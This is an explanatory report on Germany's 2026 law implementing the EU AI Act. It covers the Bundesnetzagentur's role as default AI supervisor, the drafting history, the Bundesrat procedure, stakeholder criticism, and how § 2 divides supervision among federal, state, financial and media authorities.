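# Germany's AI Act implementation law (KI-MIG) and the Bundesnetzagentur as AI supervisor

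## What EU law required of Germany and how German lawmaking works

The KI-MIG (KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz) is the German law on AI market surveillance and innovation promotion. It names the German authorities that enforce the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The Bundestag, the elected federal parliament, passed it on 11 June 2026. On 10 July the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the governments of Germany's 16 states (the Länder) sit, declined to ask for mediation with the Bundestag, which allowed the law to proceed (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, published the law on 28 July, and it took effect the next day. The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), which also regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, is now the default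 supervisor of AI in Germany.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. An EU regulation binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, so national parliaments do not have to copy it into their own statutes as they would an EU directive. The duties of a company that builds or uses AI therefore come from the EU text, and the federal government put the extra compliance cost for businesses and citizens at zero in the bill it sent to the Bundestag on 9 March 2026 (Bundesregierung, 2026). But the EU text does not specify which German office takes complaints, inspects companies or issues fines, or by what procedure. A German authority needs a statute before it can do most of those things.

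*Article 70* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market or in use and can order corrections, withdrawals or fines. Each state must also name at least one notifying authority, which authorises the independent organisations that test products. One of the market surveillance authorities must serve as the single contact point for the Commission and the other member states. In Germany the Bundesnetzagentur also has this job, and much of it is passing on information. According to the agency's *Single Point of Contact*, it collects the responsibilities and contact details of the other German authorities, reports them to the Commission, and processes what the Commission and the other member states send.

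Article 70 also requires the authorities to work independently and impartially. The state must give them enough money, equipment and permanent staff, with expertise in areas including AI technology, cybersecurity, data protection, fundamental rights and product safety, and must reassess those resources every year. A state may have one authority or several, depending on how it organises itself. Under *Recital 153* in the European Commission's text, any kind of public entity qualifies. EU law therefore left Germany free to concentrate AI supervision in one office or divide it among several.

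Other parts of the Act narrow the choice, as the Bundesregierung set out in the reasons for its bill. For AI in certain regulated products, the default is the authority that already supervises the product. For AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated business, it is the financial supervisor. For AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, a member state must pick either its data protection authorities or another body that meets the same strict conditions of independence.

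The Bundesregierung treated 2 August 2025 as the deadline for naming the authorities. Read literally, Article 70 attaches that date to two smaller duties, publishing the authorities' contact details and filing a first report on their resources, but a state can hardly publish contact details for an authority it has not named. By that measure, the KI-MIG came almost a year late. Most other member states were also behind schedule one week before the deadline, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*

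### What the AI Act regulates

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use creates, and the duties increase with the risk. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, most systems pose little or no risk.

The prohibited practices are at the top and have been illegal since 2 February 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* lists eight and gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. Emotion recognition in other settings falls under the rest of the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU regulation amending the AI Act and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material.

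High-risk AI systems are legal, but their providers have to meet the Act's strictest requirements. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's text, defines two routes into the category. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that analyses scans for signs of cancer is a plausible example, provided that the rules on medical devices require such an assessment for it. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems* counts 20 laws in Annex I. Section A includes those on medical devices, toys and radio equipment. Section B covers areas such as motor vehicles, which are still regulated mainly through the vehicle rules.

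The second way a system can be classed as high-risk is through its use in a sensitive area listed in Annex III. The Austrian regulator RTR gives the example of AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex III also covers recruitment, policing, migration and the courts. A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A provider that concludes its system is exempt must document that assessment before selling it. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people.

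The difference between the annexes matters a good deal for the German story. A medical device or a toy had a supervisor long before the AI Act. For a recruitment tool or an AI system that ranks applicants to a university, Germany had no product supervisor at all, so the real decisions about new responsibilities mostly concerned Annex III. (The high-risk duties themselves start later than planned, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*.)

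Transparency duties are much lighter than the requirements for high-risk AI systems. A company that publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic but artificial image, recording or video, generally has to disclose that AI produced it. Publishing a deepfake does not by itself make the company's software subject to the high-risk requirements.

The European Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. If a German firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model, the AI Office is responsible for the model and the German authority for the tool.

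### Checks before sale and checks afterwards

Two kinds of organisation check high-risk systems, at different times. Before the sale, the check is done by a notified body, an independent testing organisation that is often a private company. The manufacturer goes to it for a conformity assessment, an examination of whether the product or AI system meets the legal requirements. If the law requires this assessment and the system fails, the manufacturer may not put the system on the market.

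The notifying authority decides which organisations may test products but does not test products itself. Under the government's bill, it first confirms that a testing organisation meets the Act's conditions, then authorises it and reports it to the Commission and the other member states. The authorisation takes effect only if none of them objects.

A market surveillance authority works mostly on systems that are already on sale or in use. The Bundesregierung described the ordinary methods in its bill: border checks with customs, online checks with the platforms, and anonymous test purchases in shops and online. These methods come from general product law. The Future of Life Institute explains that the authorities enforce the AI Act with powers from both the Act itself and the EU's older Market Surveillance Regulation.

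Testing organisations check only some high-risk systems before sale. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the notification of these organisations applies to high-risk systems under Annex I and under number 1 of Annex III (biometrics). In the other areas of Annex III, providers assess their own systems. For a recruitment tool, the market surveillance authority may well be the first outsider to check whether the provider followed the rules, usually after employers have started using the tool. If that authority were weak, these systems would have hardly any outside control.

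### Why a federal supervisor is the exception

In Germany the Länder administer most laws, including federal ones. Under Article 83 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, they execute federal laws "in their own right" unless the constitution provides or permits otherwise. The same applies to EU law that national authorities have to enforce. In market surveillance, for example, inspectors employed by the Länder rather than the federal government check most of the toys and machines on sale in Germany.

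A federal authority with tasks across the whole country therefore needs a specific basis in the constitution, usually Article 87(3) of the Basic Law. Under that article, the federation may set up an independent federal authority by statute for any subject on which it has the power to legislate. The Bundesregierung first had to show that AI supervision is such a subject. It relied mainly on the federation's power over economic law, since the AI Act mainly regulates products. The federation can use that power only if uniform rules are needed across the country, and the Bundesregierung argued in the bill that providers and users of AI should face the same standards of supervision everywhere in Germany.

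That reasoning works well for companies but is harder to extend to the Länder's own ministries, police forces and universities, because a federal office would then be supervising state administration. The government's bill left the supervision of AI in state bodies to authorities that the Länder choose.

### Consent, objection and the mediation committee

A government bill goes through the Bundesrat twice. The first time, before the Bundestag debates it, the Länder can submit a non-binding opinion, normally within six weeks, and the government replies in writing. The Bundestag then holds three readings, with committee work after the first, and sends the adopted bill back to the Bundesrat. How much the Länder can do at that point depends on the type of law.

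Some laws cannot pass without the Bundesrat's consent. The Bundesrat's *Consent bills* sorts them into three groups: amendments to the constitution, laws with particular effects on the finances of the Länder, and laws that interfere with how the Länder organise their administration. The third group is the relevant one for AI supervision. It is narrow because the Länder may normally depart from federal rules on authorities and procedures, and a federal law containing such rules needs consent only if it takes away that freedom.

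The Bundesrat can object to every other law, but the Bundestag can overrule the objection. These objection laws made up 51 percent of the laws promulgated between 1949 and 2021, according to *Bundesrat*, a leaflet from the federal agency for civic education (bpb), and their share has grown since a 2006 reform. The KI-MIG is an objection law. Its opening formula mentions only that the Bundestag adopted it, while a consent law's formula would also mention the Bundesrat's approval.

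The Bundesrat's *Legislative initiatives* explains that the chamber must call the mediation committee before it can object to a law. The committee, a joint body of Bundestag and Bundesrat members, looks for a compromise and can propose changes, but both chambers have to vote on them. Once mediation is over, the Bundesrat has two weeks to object. If an absolute majority of the Bundesrat backs the objection, an absolute majority of all Bundestag members can override it. If two-thirds of the Bundesrat back it, an override needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag, and these must also amount to a majority of its members. A government with a working majority can usually reach the first threshold. The objection therefore only delays the law, as the Bundestag's *Vermittlungsverfahren* also explains, but delay can be a real threat when a law is already late.

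The decisive vote on an objection law is therefore often the vote on whether to call the mediation committee. If the committee is not called, the Bundesrat cannot object and the law passes.

That vote needs an absolute majority, which is 35 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes. Each state has between three and six votes, depending on its population, but small states have more votes relative to their population than large ones. A state must cast all its votes the same way. Many state governments are coalitions, which have a reason to abstain when the partners cannot agree.

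An abstention has the same effect as a no because only votes in favour count towards the 35, as the Bundesrat explains in *Plenary Session Voting*. A motion for mediation with 34 votes in favour and 35 abstentions would fail, even though nobody voted against it. Abstentions therefore help a law to pass when the motion is to call the mediation committee, but help to defeat it when the motion is to consent to the law. Because the KI-MIG is an objection law, its critics among the Länder had to find 35 votes in favour of mediation, while its supporters needed none.

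Such a vote can be difficult to reconstruct. The Bundesrat usually votes by show of hands, its president generally counts only the hands in favour, and the chamber does not normally record how each state voted, although several states publish their own votes.

### The Bundesnetzagentur

The Bundesnetzagentur, the agency at the centre of the law, dates from 1998 and is based in Bonn. The encyclopedia entry *Federal Network Agency* gives its staff as 2,832, without a date. Most of its work concerns markets that depend on networks. In energy, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Federal Network Agency for Electricity, Gas, Telecommunications, Post and Railway*, it supervises network operators together with state regulators, ensures that suppliers can use the grids on equal terms, and has tasks in expanding the electricity grid. In telecoms, it manages radio frequencies and telephone numbers, tracks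 down interference and pursues misuse of numbers.

The agency's role in digital regulation is more recent. Since May 2024 it has housed Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, which oversees online platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and platforms' duties. The coordinator takes complaints from users and works with other German authorities and with the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms itself. This work is fairly similar to the job the AI Act created. The agency also had experience with product law, because it was already the notifying authority for radio equipment.

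The Bundesnetzagentur is a federal agency under the economics ministry, but the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation oversees part of its work, including the staff that the AI bill provided for.

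## The drafts and the missed deadline, 2024 to February 2026

The federal government wrote three drafts of the law before it reached parliament. All three have the same official title, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (draft of a law to implement the AI Act), so they are easiest to tell apart by short name and date.

Germany's economics and justice ministries, then called the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz and the Bundesministerium der Justiz, wrote the first draft, the KI-Marktüberwachungsgesetz (AI market surveillance act), or KIMÜG. It is undated but appears to have been written between August 2024 and May 2025. The ministries treated the AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024 as past, expected the German law to take effect during 2025, and used names that both lost when the government changed in May 2025. The draft was unfinished,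 with the ministries' shares of the cost left as "x:y" and a note to check one passage again after hearing from interest groups.

The governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats collapsed in November 2024, and Germany elected a new Bundestag in February 2025. A coalition under Friedrich Merz took office that May and created a ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation, which took over the bill. heise online's *AI Act* attributes the delay to the collapse and the election.

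That explains why Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025, but it explains the next six months of delay less well. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung (2025) dated its draft, the first version named KI-MIG, 11 September, 40 days after the deadline. Much of it repeated the KIMÜG draft word for word, including the clause on the independence of the AI market surveillance chamber. Even so, the cabinet took another five months to adopt the bill, on 11 February 2026.

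Several questions were still open in September. The digital ministry had left the budget figures blank, was still reviewing how to involve the data protection authorities, and expected to adapt the rules on fines after talks between the Commission and the member states. It had also not yet dealt with AI in the Länder's own offices. Settling these questions within the government probably took up much of the five months.

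Two days after the cabinet meeting, Merz sent the Bundesregierung's bill (2026) to the Bundesrat and classed it as especially urgent. That allowed the government to send the bill to the Bundestag after three weeks instead of the usual six.

### Six months without a supervisor

The AI Act continued to apply despite the missed deadline. Its bans on certain AI practices had applied since February 2025, as had the duty of companies to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which the Commission's AI Office oversees, began to apply on 2 August 2025, as did most of the Act's rules on penalties. The duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until later.

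The gap therefore mattered most for the bans. An employer in Germany who used AI to track employees' emotions was breaking the law, but no German authority had the power under the AI Act to inspect the system or impose a fine. Under other laws, a data protection authority could still act if the employer processed personal data unlawfully, and the employees could in principle go to court. The practical damage in these months was probably limited because so few duties were in force.

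Companies were preparing for rules without knowing who would apply them. In his letter to the Bundesrat, Merz wrote that companies and public bodies needed the government to name the competent authority before they could meet their legal obligations.

Without a mandate, the Bundesnetzagentur could explain the AI Act but not enforce it. In July 2025, a month before the deadline, it opened an AI service desk, which offers general information and an interactive tool for checking whether the Act covers a system. Its explanations were not binding, and it could not carry out inspections or issue orders when it suspected a violation. It also did not get the roughly 36 new posts that the old government had planned in the KIMÜG draft. Those were due as soon as the law took effect, which was expected in 2025.

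The Commission had not taken formal action against Germany by the time the cabinet finished the bill. In his letter of 13 February 2026, Merz warned of possible infringement proceedings, in which the Commission can eventually take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. The warning would make little sense if a case were already open. Germany was also not an obvious first target, since most member states were late.

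Some countries were faster, though. Denmark's parliament passed its implementing law on 8 May 2025, and the law took effect on the deadline, 2 August. Italy missed the deadline by about two months. Its Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025, which made the national agencies for digital affairs and cybersecurity the country's AI authorities, took effect on 10 October. By then, Germany had a four-week-old ministry draft. The comparison is a little unfair to Germany, because neither Denmark nor Italy has to accommodate 16 state administrations when setting up a new supervisor.

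### What changed between the drafts

The basic design hardly changed. In all three versions, the Bundesnetzagentur is the default authority, existing product and financial supervisors keep responsibility for their fields, and a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur handles the most sensitive state uses of AI. The big changes came late and concerned the Länder and the number of staff.

| | KIMÜG draft, 2024 or early 2025 | Digital ministry's draft, 11 September 2025 | Cabinet bill, 11 February 2026 |
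|---|---|---|---|
| Main authority | Bundesnetzagentur, except for regulated products and finance | Same | Same, with new exceptions for Länder bodies and media |
| Role of the Länder | Existing powers over press, broadcasting and media untouched | No clause on media or Länder bodies | Own authorities for Länder bodies and for media |
| Independent chamber | President and two vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur | Same members, plus an annual report to the Bundestag | Same members, but no supervision of Länder bodies |
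| Support for companies | Regulatory sandbox, training, 30-day rule for tests | Same, with a separate list of support tasks | Same, with priority sandbox access for universities and research institutes too |
| New posts at the Bundesnetzagentur | 129 by 2027 | Left blank | 43 |

The cabinet bill slightly narrowed the Bundesnetzagentur's role. The first two drafts had also made it the default notifying authority. The bill dropped that rule, although the Bundesregierung still described the agency that way in its reasons for the bill. A new clause also limits the agency's powers over the federal tax administration. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax office is breaking the AI Act, it may use its enforcement powers only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two cannot agree in time, the finance ministry takes over the case, even though the suspected office is one of its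 own.

The cabinet bill nearly reversed the earlier drafts' approach to the Länder. In the KIMÜG draft, the economics and justice ministries had listed education, public benefits, policing and migration among the areas the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise, without distinguishing private companies from state ministries. The digital ministry kept this approach and even dropped the clause on the media. Under the cabinet bill, each state chooses the authority that supervises AI in its own public bodies, and authorities under state law also supervise AI that media providers use for journalism or advertising. This leaves much of the work with the Länder. The Bundesregierung estimated the yearly cost to public administration at about €49 million, of which €33.1 million would fall on the Länder and municipalities.

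This also made the chamber's remit narrower than it looks. Under the cabinet bill, the chamber does not supervise state police forces that use AI, and most police officers in Germany work for a state. It still supervises federal bodies such as the Federal Police, as well as companies that sell such systems. None of the drafts allowed it to review individual decisions to use facial recognition on recorded footage, because courts can already do so. The later two versions extended this limit to live identification in public places.

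The drafts provided for steadily more support for companies. The KIMÜG draft put most of it among the tasks of the coordination centre, and the word "innovation" entered the law's name only in September 2025. Under all three versions, a company that wants to test a high-risk Annex III system in real conditions before selling it must submit a plan, and it has permission if it hears nothing within 30 days. Under the September draft, the company would have sent its plan to whichever authority was responsible, and the Bundesnetzagentur would have given the approval. The cabinet bill left both steps with the responsible authority.

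The cut in staff is harder to explain. The cabinet bill gave the Bundesnetzagentur exactly a third of the posts in the KIMÜG draft. Moving state bodies to the Länder reduces the agency's work, but probably not by two-thirds. The cut is partly explained by the new government's plan to buy in expertise. The yearly budget for IT, the sandbox, outside experts and similar items rose from €1.4 million to €6.3 million, so total running costs fell by only about a third, from roughly €18.4 million to €12.5 million. The Bundesregierung reasoned that the agency's own staff often have broad knowledge but don't specialise in particular areas of AI. It also expected to review the number of posts later.

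### Why the Bundesnetzagentur

In the KIMÜG draft, the economics and justice ministries gave their reasons for choosing the Bundesnetzagentur. After the change of government, the new Bundesregierung repeated most of them in February 2026.

Both governments had considered a single authority for every AI system in the country, possibly based on a treaty between the federation and the Länder. They rejected it mainly because the process could not finish before the deadline. That was a fair point in the KIMÜG draft, but the Bundesregierung was still making it in February 2026, six months after the deadline had passed. It could have argued instead that a treaty would delay Germany further. Spain had adopted the statute of its new AI supervision agency in August 2023, but the German ministries had started too late for anything similar.

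The government also had a political reason for choosing the Bundesnetzagentur. When the cabinet adopted the bill, heise online quoted Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, as saying, "We are not building an additional bloated authority." The government wanted to concentrate more digital regulation at the Bundesnetzagentur and planned to make it responsible for the EU's rules on access to data as well.

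Both governments also turned down the opposite option, which was to leave all supervision to the Länder, because they wanted uniform standards.

The data protection authorities were a more serious alternative, since the AI Act itself names them as candidates to supervise AI used in policing, migration, justice and elections. They had claimed all AI supervision for themselves. The economics and justice ministries answered that splitting the work would make responsibilities unclear and leave companies and public offices with several contacts. They added that different authorities might interpret the Act differently, because data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. The ministries also argued that AI specialists are scarce, and that it would be "inefficient and uneconomical" for authorities to compete for them and each build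 up their own expertise.

The argument about specialists is good, but it fits the KIMÜG draft better than the cabinet bill. Under the cabinet bill, up to 16 states may each need their own AI experts, creating the competition for staff that the government wanted to avoid. The argument about product regulation is weaker for these systems, because when a police force or an asylum office uses AI, the main danger is usually to people's rights.

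After choosing the Bundesnetzagentur, the ministries had to make part of it fully independent, as the AI Act requires for these systems. They considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department within it. They chose a chamber because the agency already has panels that decide cases in its other fields, and a chamber could draw on the agency's existing staff and experience. They gave the seats to the president and vice-presidents because the subject required senior people. The Federal President appoints all three, which is a form of appointment the EU conditions allow.

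### Responses to the drafts

The Weizenbaum Institute, a publicly funded research institute in Berlin, wrote the most detailed response to the September draft. Braun, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) went through the draft section by section in *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. They welcomed the coordination centre, the single office for complaints and the choice of an existing independent agency. Their objections mostly concerned the state's own use of AI.

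Braun and colleagues doubted that the constitution allows a federal agency to supervise AI in state offices. They cited the Federal Constitutional Court, which treats the federal and state administrations as separate in principle. Schools, universities and many immigration decisions are state matters. If a state used AI to recruit its own civil servants, a federal agency would check its personnel decisions. The draft did not explicitly say that the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise public bodies, but Braun and colleagues inferred it because the draft exempted those bodies from fines, and the exemption would otherwise have been pointless.

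The cabinet bill removed this problem by returning supervision of state bodies to the Länder. It is unclear whether the institute influenced this change. Legal scholars had been raising the same doubts since 2024, and the Bundesregierung stated that no single submission had substantially determined the bill's content.

Braun and colleagues had less success with their criticism of the chamber. The AI Act takes its standard for the chamber's independence from an EU directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice. That directive requires a supervisory authority to have its own public annual budget and members with suitable qualifications, particularly in data protection. The September draft gave the chamber neither its own budget nor a rule on qualifications, and the president of an agency for energy and telecoms may well have no background in data protection. Drawing on earlier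 legal criticism, Braun and colleagues also asked whether a committee inside an agency counts as an authority.

In the KIMÜG draft, the economics and justice ministries argued that "authority" has a broad meaning and that the chamber can sit inside a larger agency without harm as long as nobody can give it instructions. This argument addresses instructions and appointments, but not the budget or qualifications. The cabinet bill left both points unchanged, and this is probably the most serious legal weakness the government took into parliament. Braun and colleagues preferred to have the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection supervise these systems. They pointed out that the commissioner also checks how companies process and manage data, so the office's experience goes beyond fundamental rights.

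They also wanted to drop the 30-day rule, but it stayed in the bill. The AI Act allows a member state to treat silence as approval but does not require it, and they thought a test that may endanger people's rights should not start just because an authority did not reply.

So did the exemption from fines for public bodies, which had first appeared in the September draft. The AI Act tells member states to decide "to what extent" authorities can face fines. Braun and colleagues read this as allowing states to limit such fines but not to rule them out. An extent can arguably be zero, but their reading gets some support from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets states decide "whether and to what extent", while the AI Act leaves out "whether".

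The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which represents AI companies, took the opposite view on several points. Its paper, *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), refers in its title to the ministry draft, but it dates from 19 February 2026 and discusses clauses that only the cabinet bill contains. The association supported the chamber in principle because it expected a specialised and technically competent supervisor to apply the law uniformly. It praised the 30-day rule as a strong signal against delays that hold back innovation.

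The KI Bundesverband mainly complained about the change that had addressed the Weizenbaum Institute's constitutional objection. A company that sells AI software to schools across Germany might now have to deal with 16 authorities, each with its own interpretation and procedure. The association argued that the coordination centre would not solve this, because guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur does not bind state authorities. It also doubted that every state could find enough qualified staff.

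It accepted that the constitution requires some division of powers. Within those limits, it asked that companies selling nationwide have one lead contact, whichever state authority is formally responsible. It also asked that the law include a binding procedure for federal and state authorities to settle differences of interpretation, similar to the one data protection authorities use under the GDPR.

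## Which authority supervises which AI systems

A company has to work out its supervisor from section 2 (§ 2) of the KI-MIG, based on what the AI system is part of, who uses it and for what purpose. The law, which the Bundesrat let pass in July 2026, does not provide the lead contact that the KI Bundesverband wanted. The Bundestag changed some details of the February bill but kept its division of tasks.

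§ 2(1) makes the Bundesnetzagentur the default supervisor. Paragraphs 2 to 8 set out many exceptions and special cases. The table shows how these rules apply to nine AI systems.

| AI system | Authority | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening software at a private firm | Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(1) |
| AI medical device in a private clinic | The authority that already supervises medical devices, usually a state one | § 2(2) |
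| Private bank's credit scoring | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor | § 2(3) |
| Independent insurance broker's AI system | Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(4) with § 2(1) |
| Face recognition used by the Federal Police | AI market surveillance chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur | § 2(5) |
| The same software used by a state police force | Authority chosen by that state | § 2(6) |
| Ranking of applicants at a state university | Authority chosen by that state | § 2(6) |
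| Newspaper's image generator, used to illustrate articles | Media authority under state law | § 2(8) |
| Federal tax office's risk model | Bundesnetzagentur, but it can enforce only with the finance ministry's agreement. If they do not agree in time, the ministry takes over | § 2(1) with § 2(7) |

Which authority supervises an AI system depends on who uses it and for what purpose, as well as on the software. If a state ministry used CV-screening software, a state authority would supervise that use. If a bank used AI to choose staff instead of borrowers, the Bundesnetzagentur would be responsible, because recruitment is not a regulated financial activity.

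All these authorities enforce the same EU rules, namely the bans, the requirements for high-risk systems and the transparency duties. According to the Bundesregierung, they can also check whether a provider correctly classified its system as not high-risk. This matters because a provider that misclassifies its system may skip most of the Act's requirements.

It was less clear who would enforce the right to an explanation, which people have when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions about them. In October 2025 vzbv (2025), the federation of German consumer organisations, asked for the law to assign this task to the market surveillance authorities. The Bundestag's digital committee confirmed in the reasons of its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) that these authorities have the task, but it did not change the wording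 of § 2. German courts usually consult such reasons when a statute is unclear, so the committee's confirmation is probably enough.

### The Bundesnetzagentur's own share

The default rule mostly covers the sensitive areas in Annex III. When the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) gave AI in worker management, critical infrastructure and education as examples. It also mentioned AI in radio equipment, but its authority there comes from § 2(2), because it already supervised radio equipment as a regulated product.

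In education, the Bundesnetzagentur mainly supervises AI in private schools and universities, along with companies that sell AI software for education, because most German schools and universities are public bodies of the Länder. It supervises a much larger share of the AI used in worker management, since most people in Germany work for private employers.

Some high-risk AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements. According to the Bundesregierung's bill, the authority responsible for such a system under the KI-MIG also enforces the Cyber Resilience Act for it. The provider of the CV-screening software could therefore deal with the Bundesnetzagentur on security as well.

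### Regulated products

Under § 2(2), the authorities that already supervise the products listed in Annex I Section A also supervise the AI in them. Many of these are state authorities, so the Länder would have had a large part in AI supervision even if the law had made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for AI used by their police and universities.

The German government wanted to spare manufacturers a second supervisor. This makes sense because an inspector of medical devices already knows how a manufacturer tests its product and which failures injure patients, and has to consider the AI together with the rest of the device anyway. The drawback is that every product authority now needs some knowledge of AI.

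§ 2(2) goes slightly further than the EU default. Article 74(3) of the AI Act assigns high-risk systems to the product authorities, while § 2(2) covers AI systems connected with these products whether or not they are high-risk. For example, the toy authority supervises a chatbot in a talking toy even if the chatbot does not count as high-risk. The Länder addressed the relationship between the two provisions in their opinion on the bill, which the Bundestag printed.

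§ 2(2) does not cover cars or the other products in Section B, which has included machinery since the 2026 changes to the AI Act. The Bundesregierung expected that if new EU laws bring more of these products into the AI Act's system, the authorities set up under those laws would also supervise the AI.

### Banks, insurers and brokers

Under § 2(3), BaFin supervises an AI system if one of 25 listed kinds of company sells it, puts it into service or uses it, and the system is also directly connected with a regulated financial activity. The list includes banks, insurers, payment institutions, crypto service providers and crowdfunding platforms. The Bundesregierung gave credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as its main examples, both of which are in Annex III.

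The phrase "directly connected" is open to interpretation. A chatbot that recommends investments to a bank's customers clearly meets the condition, and one that only gives branch opening hours probably doesn't. Many banks will have a chatbot somewhere in between, such as one that answers general questions but also helps people apply for a loan.

BaFin's remit is also wider than EU law requires. It includes companies that BaFin supervises only under German law. It also includes the largest banks, although the European Central Bank (ECB) is their main supervisor. The AI Act gives the ECB no market surveillance tasks, so a national authority has to take them on.

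Under § 2(4), financial companies that are not on BaFin's list have their AI checked by their usual financial supervisor. The Bundestag added an exception for several kinds of intermediary that operate under trade law, including insurance and mortgage brokers, and its committee explained that the Bundesnetzagentur supervises them. An insurer and an independent broker could therefore have different supervisors even if they use similar software to assess the same customer. This is awkward, but BaFin would also have been a new supervisor for these brokers, since it does not normally supervise them.

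Two authorities can supervise credit scoring. A credit bureau that calculates scores and sells them to landlords is not on BaFin's list, so the Bundesnetzagentur would probably supervise it. If a bank uses the bureau's score to decide on a loan, BaFin supervises that use.

The law leaves unclear which authority supervises savings banks. Most are public bodies under municipal control, so § 2(6) on state bodies could apply to them in addition to § 2(3) on banks, and the law does not rank the two paragraphs. BaFin is the more sensible choice, because it already supervises these banks and the AI Act makes the financial supervisor the default. The overlap could still give a savings bank grounds to dispute an order.

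### Police, courts and state bodies

Under § 2(5), the AI market surveillance chamber supervises high-risk systems in three fields: law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. This includes biometric systems, such as face recognition, if they are intended for use in one of these fields. A company that uses face recognition to control access to its own laboratory would instead deal with the ordinary part of the Bundesnetzagentur, if the Act's high-risk rules applied to its system at all.

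The chamber has no authority over public bodies of the Länder, because § 2(6) takes precedence. The exception also covers municipalities, so it includes a city's welfare office as well as a state's police, courts and tax offices.

Each state can choose the authority that supervises AI in its own offices. For policing, migration, justice and elections, that authority has to meet the same EU conditions of independence as the chamber. The state's data protection authority would qualify, but an ordinary department of its interior ministry would not, since the minister could give it instructions. For uses such as a university's admissions software, only the AI Act's general requirements of independence and impartiality apply, so a state could have two AI authorities.

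The Bundesnetzagentur describes the division as a hybrid approach in which the body with the most relevant expertise supervises. This describes the rules for medical devices and banks well, but it does not really explain § 2(6), which follows from the federal structure. A state may have to supervise its police force's software even if it has no office with experience of AI, unless it delegates the work to the Bundesnetzagentur.

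If a company sells face recognition software to police forces across Germany, many authorities can supervise the same product. The chamber supervises the Federal Police's use of it, and each state's authority supervises use by that state's force. The law is less clear about who supervises the company itself. The exception in § 2(6) applies where state bodies sell an AI system, put it into service or use it, so on a narrow reading the chamber still supervises the company's own duties. But the Bundesregierung described the exception as covering the AI systems that state bodies use, which could include the company's duties too. The narrow reading seems better, because federal supervision raises the constitutional problem for state offices but not for private firms.

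The wording of § 2(5) also leaves a gap for banned systems, because it mentions only high-risk ones. For example, the AI Act prohibits software that builds a face database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. If the Federal Police used such software, the default rule in § 2(1), read literally, would send the case to the ordinary part of the Bundesnetzagentur, which lacks the chamber's explicit protection from instructions. This is probably lawful, since the AI Act requires the special independence only for high-risk systems, but it is strange that a more serious violation would go to a less protected supervisor.

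### The newspaper and the tax office

Under § 2(8), the media authorities of the Länder supervise AI that a media provider uses for journalism or advertising in its media services. The federal government wanted authorities at a distance from the state to do this, to protect the freedom of the press and broadcasting.

Whether a use counts as journalism depends on its actual purpose, not on what else the software could do. The Bundesregierung took its test from data protection law. The user must aim to publish information, opinions or ideas to an indefinite audience, and must do at least some editorial work on the material. Research, editing and archiving also count if they serve reporting. A company's public relations work does not count, because informing the public is only a side effect of it.

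A newspaper that uses an image generator to illustrate an article deals with the media authority, for example over whether it has to label a realistic picture as artificial. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the company that sells the generator to all kinds of customers. It also supervises any AI the newspaper uses to sort job applications.

The media authority should also be responsible for a generator that a newspaper develops itself, because the statute covers media providers that put AI into service for journalism. In its official reasons for the law, the Bundesregierung confusingly wrote that a provider acting for journalistic purposes remains under supervision "according to paragraph 1", which would mean the Bundesnetzagentur. This is probably a slip for the first sentence of paragraph 8.

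Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, is a federal body, so its internal supervisory rules apply instead of state media law.

The rule on tax authorities covers only federal tax authorities, and only when they administer taxes and duties, so a federal tax office's recruitment software follows the normal rules. Germany's local tax offices belong to the Länder and fall under § 2(6).

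The Bundesnetzagentur can start an investigation of the risk model in the table on its own. The Bundesregierung explained that the agency needs the finance ministry's agreement only for enforcement, not for fact-finding. If the agency concludes that the model violates the AI Act, it can set the ministry a reasonable deadline to agree to a measure.

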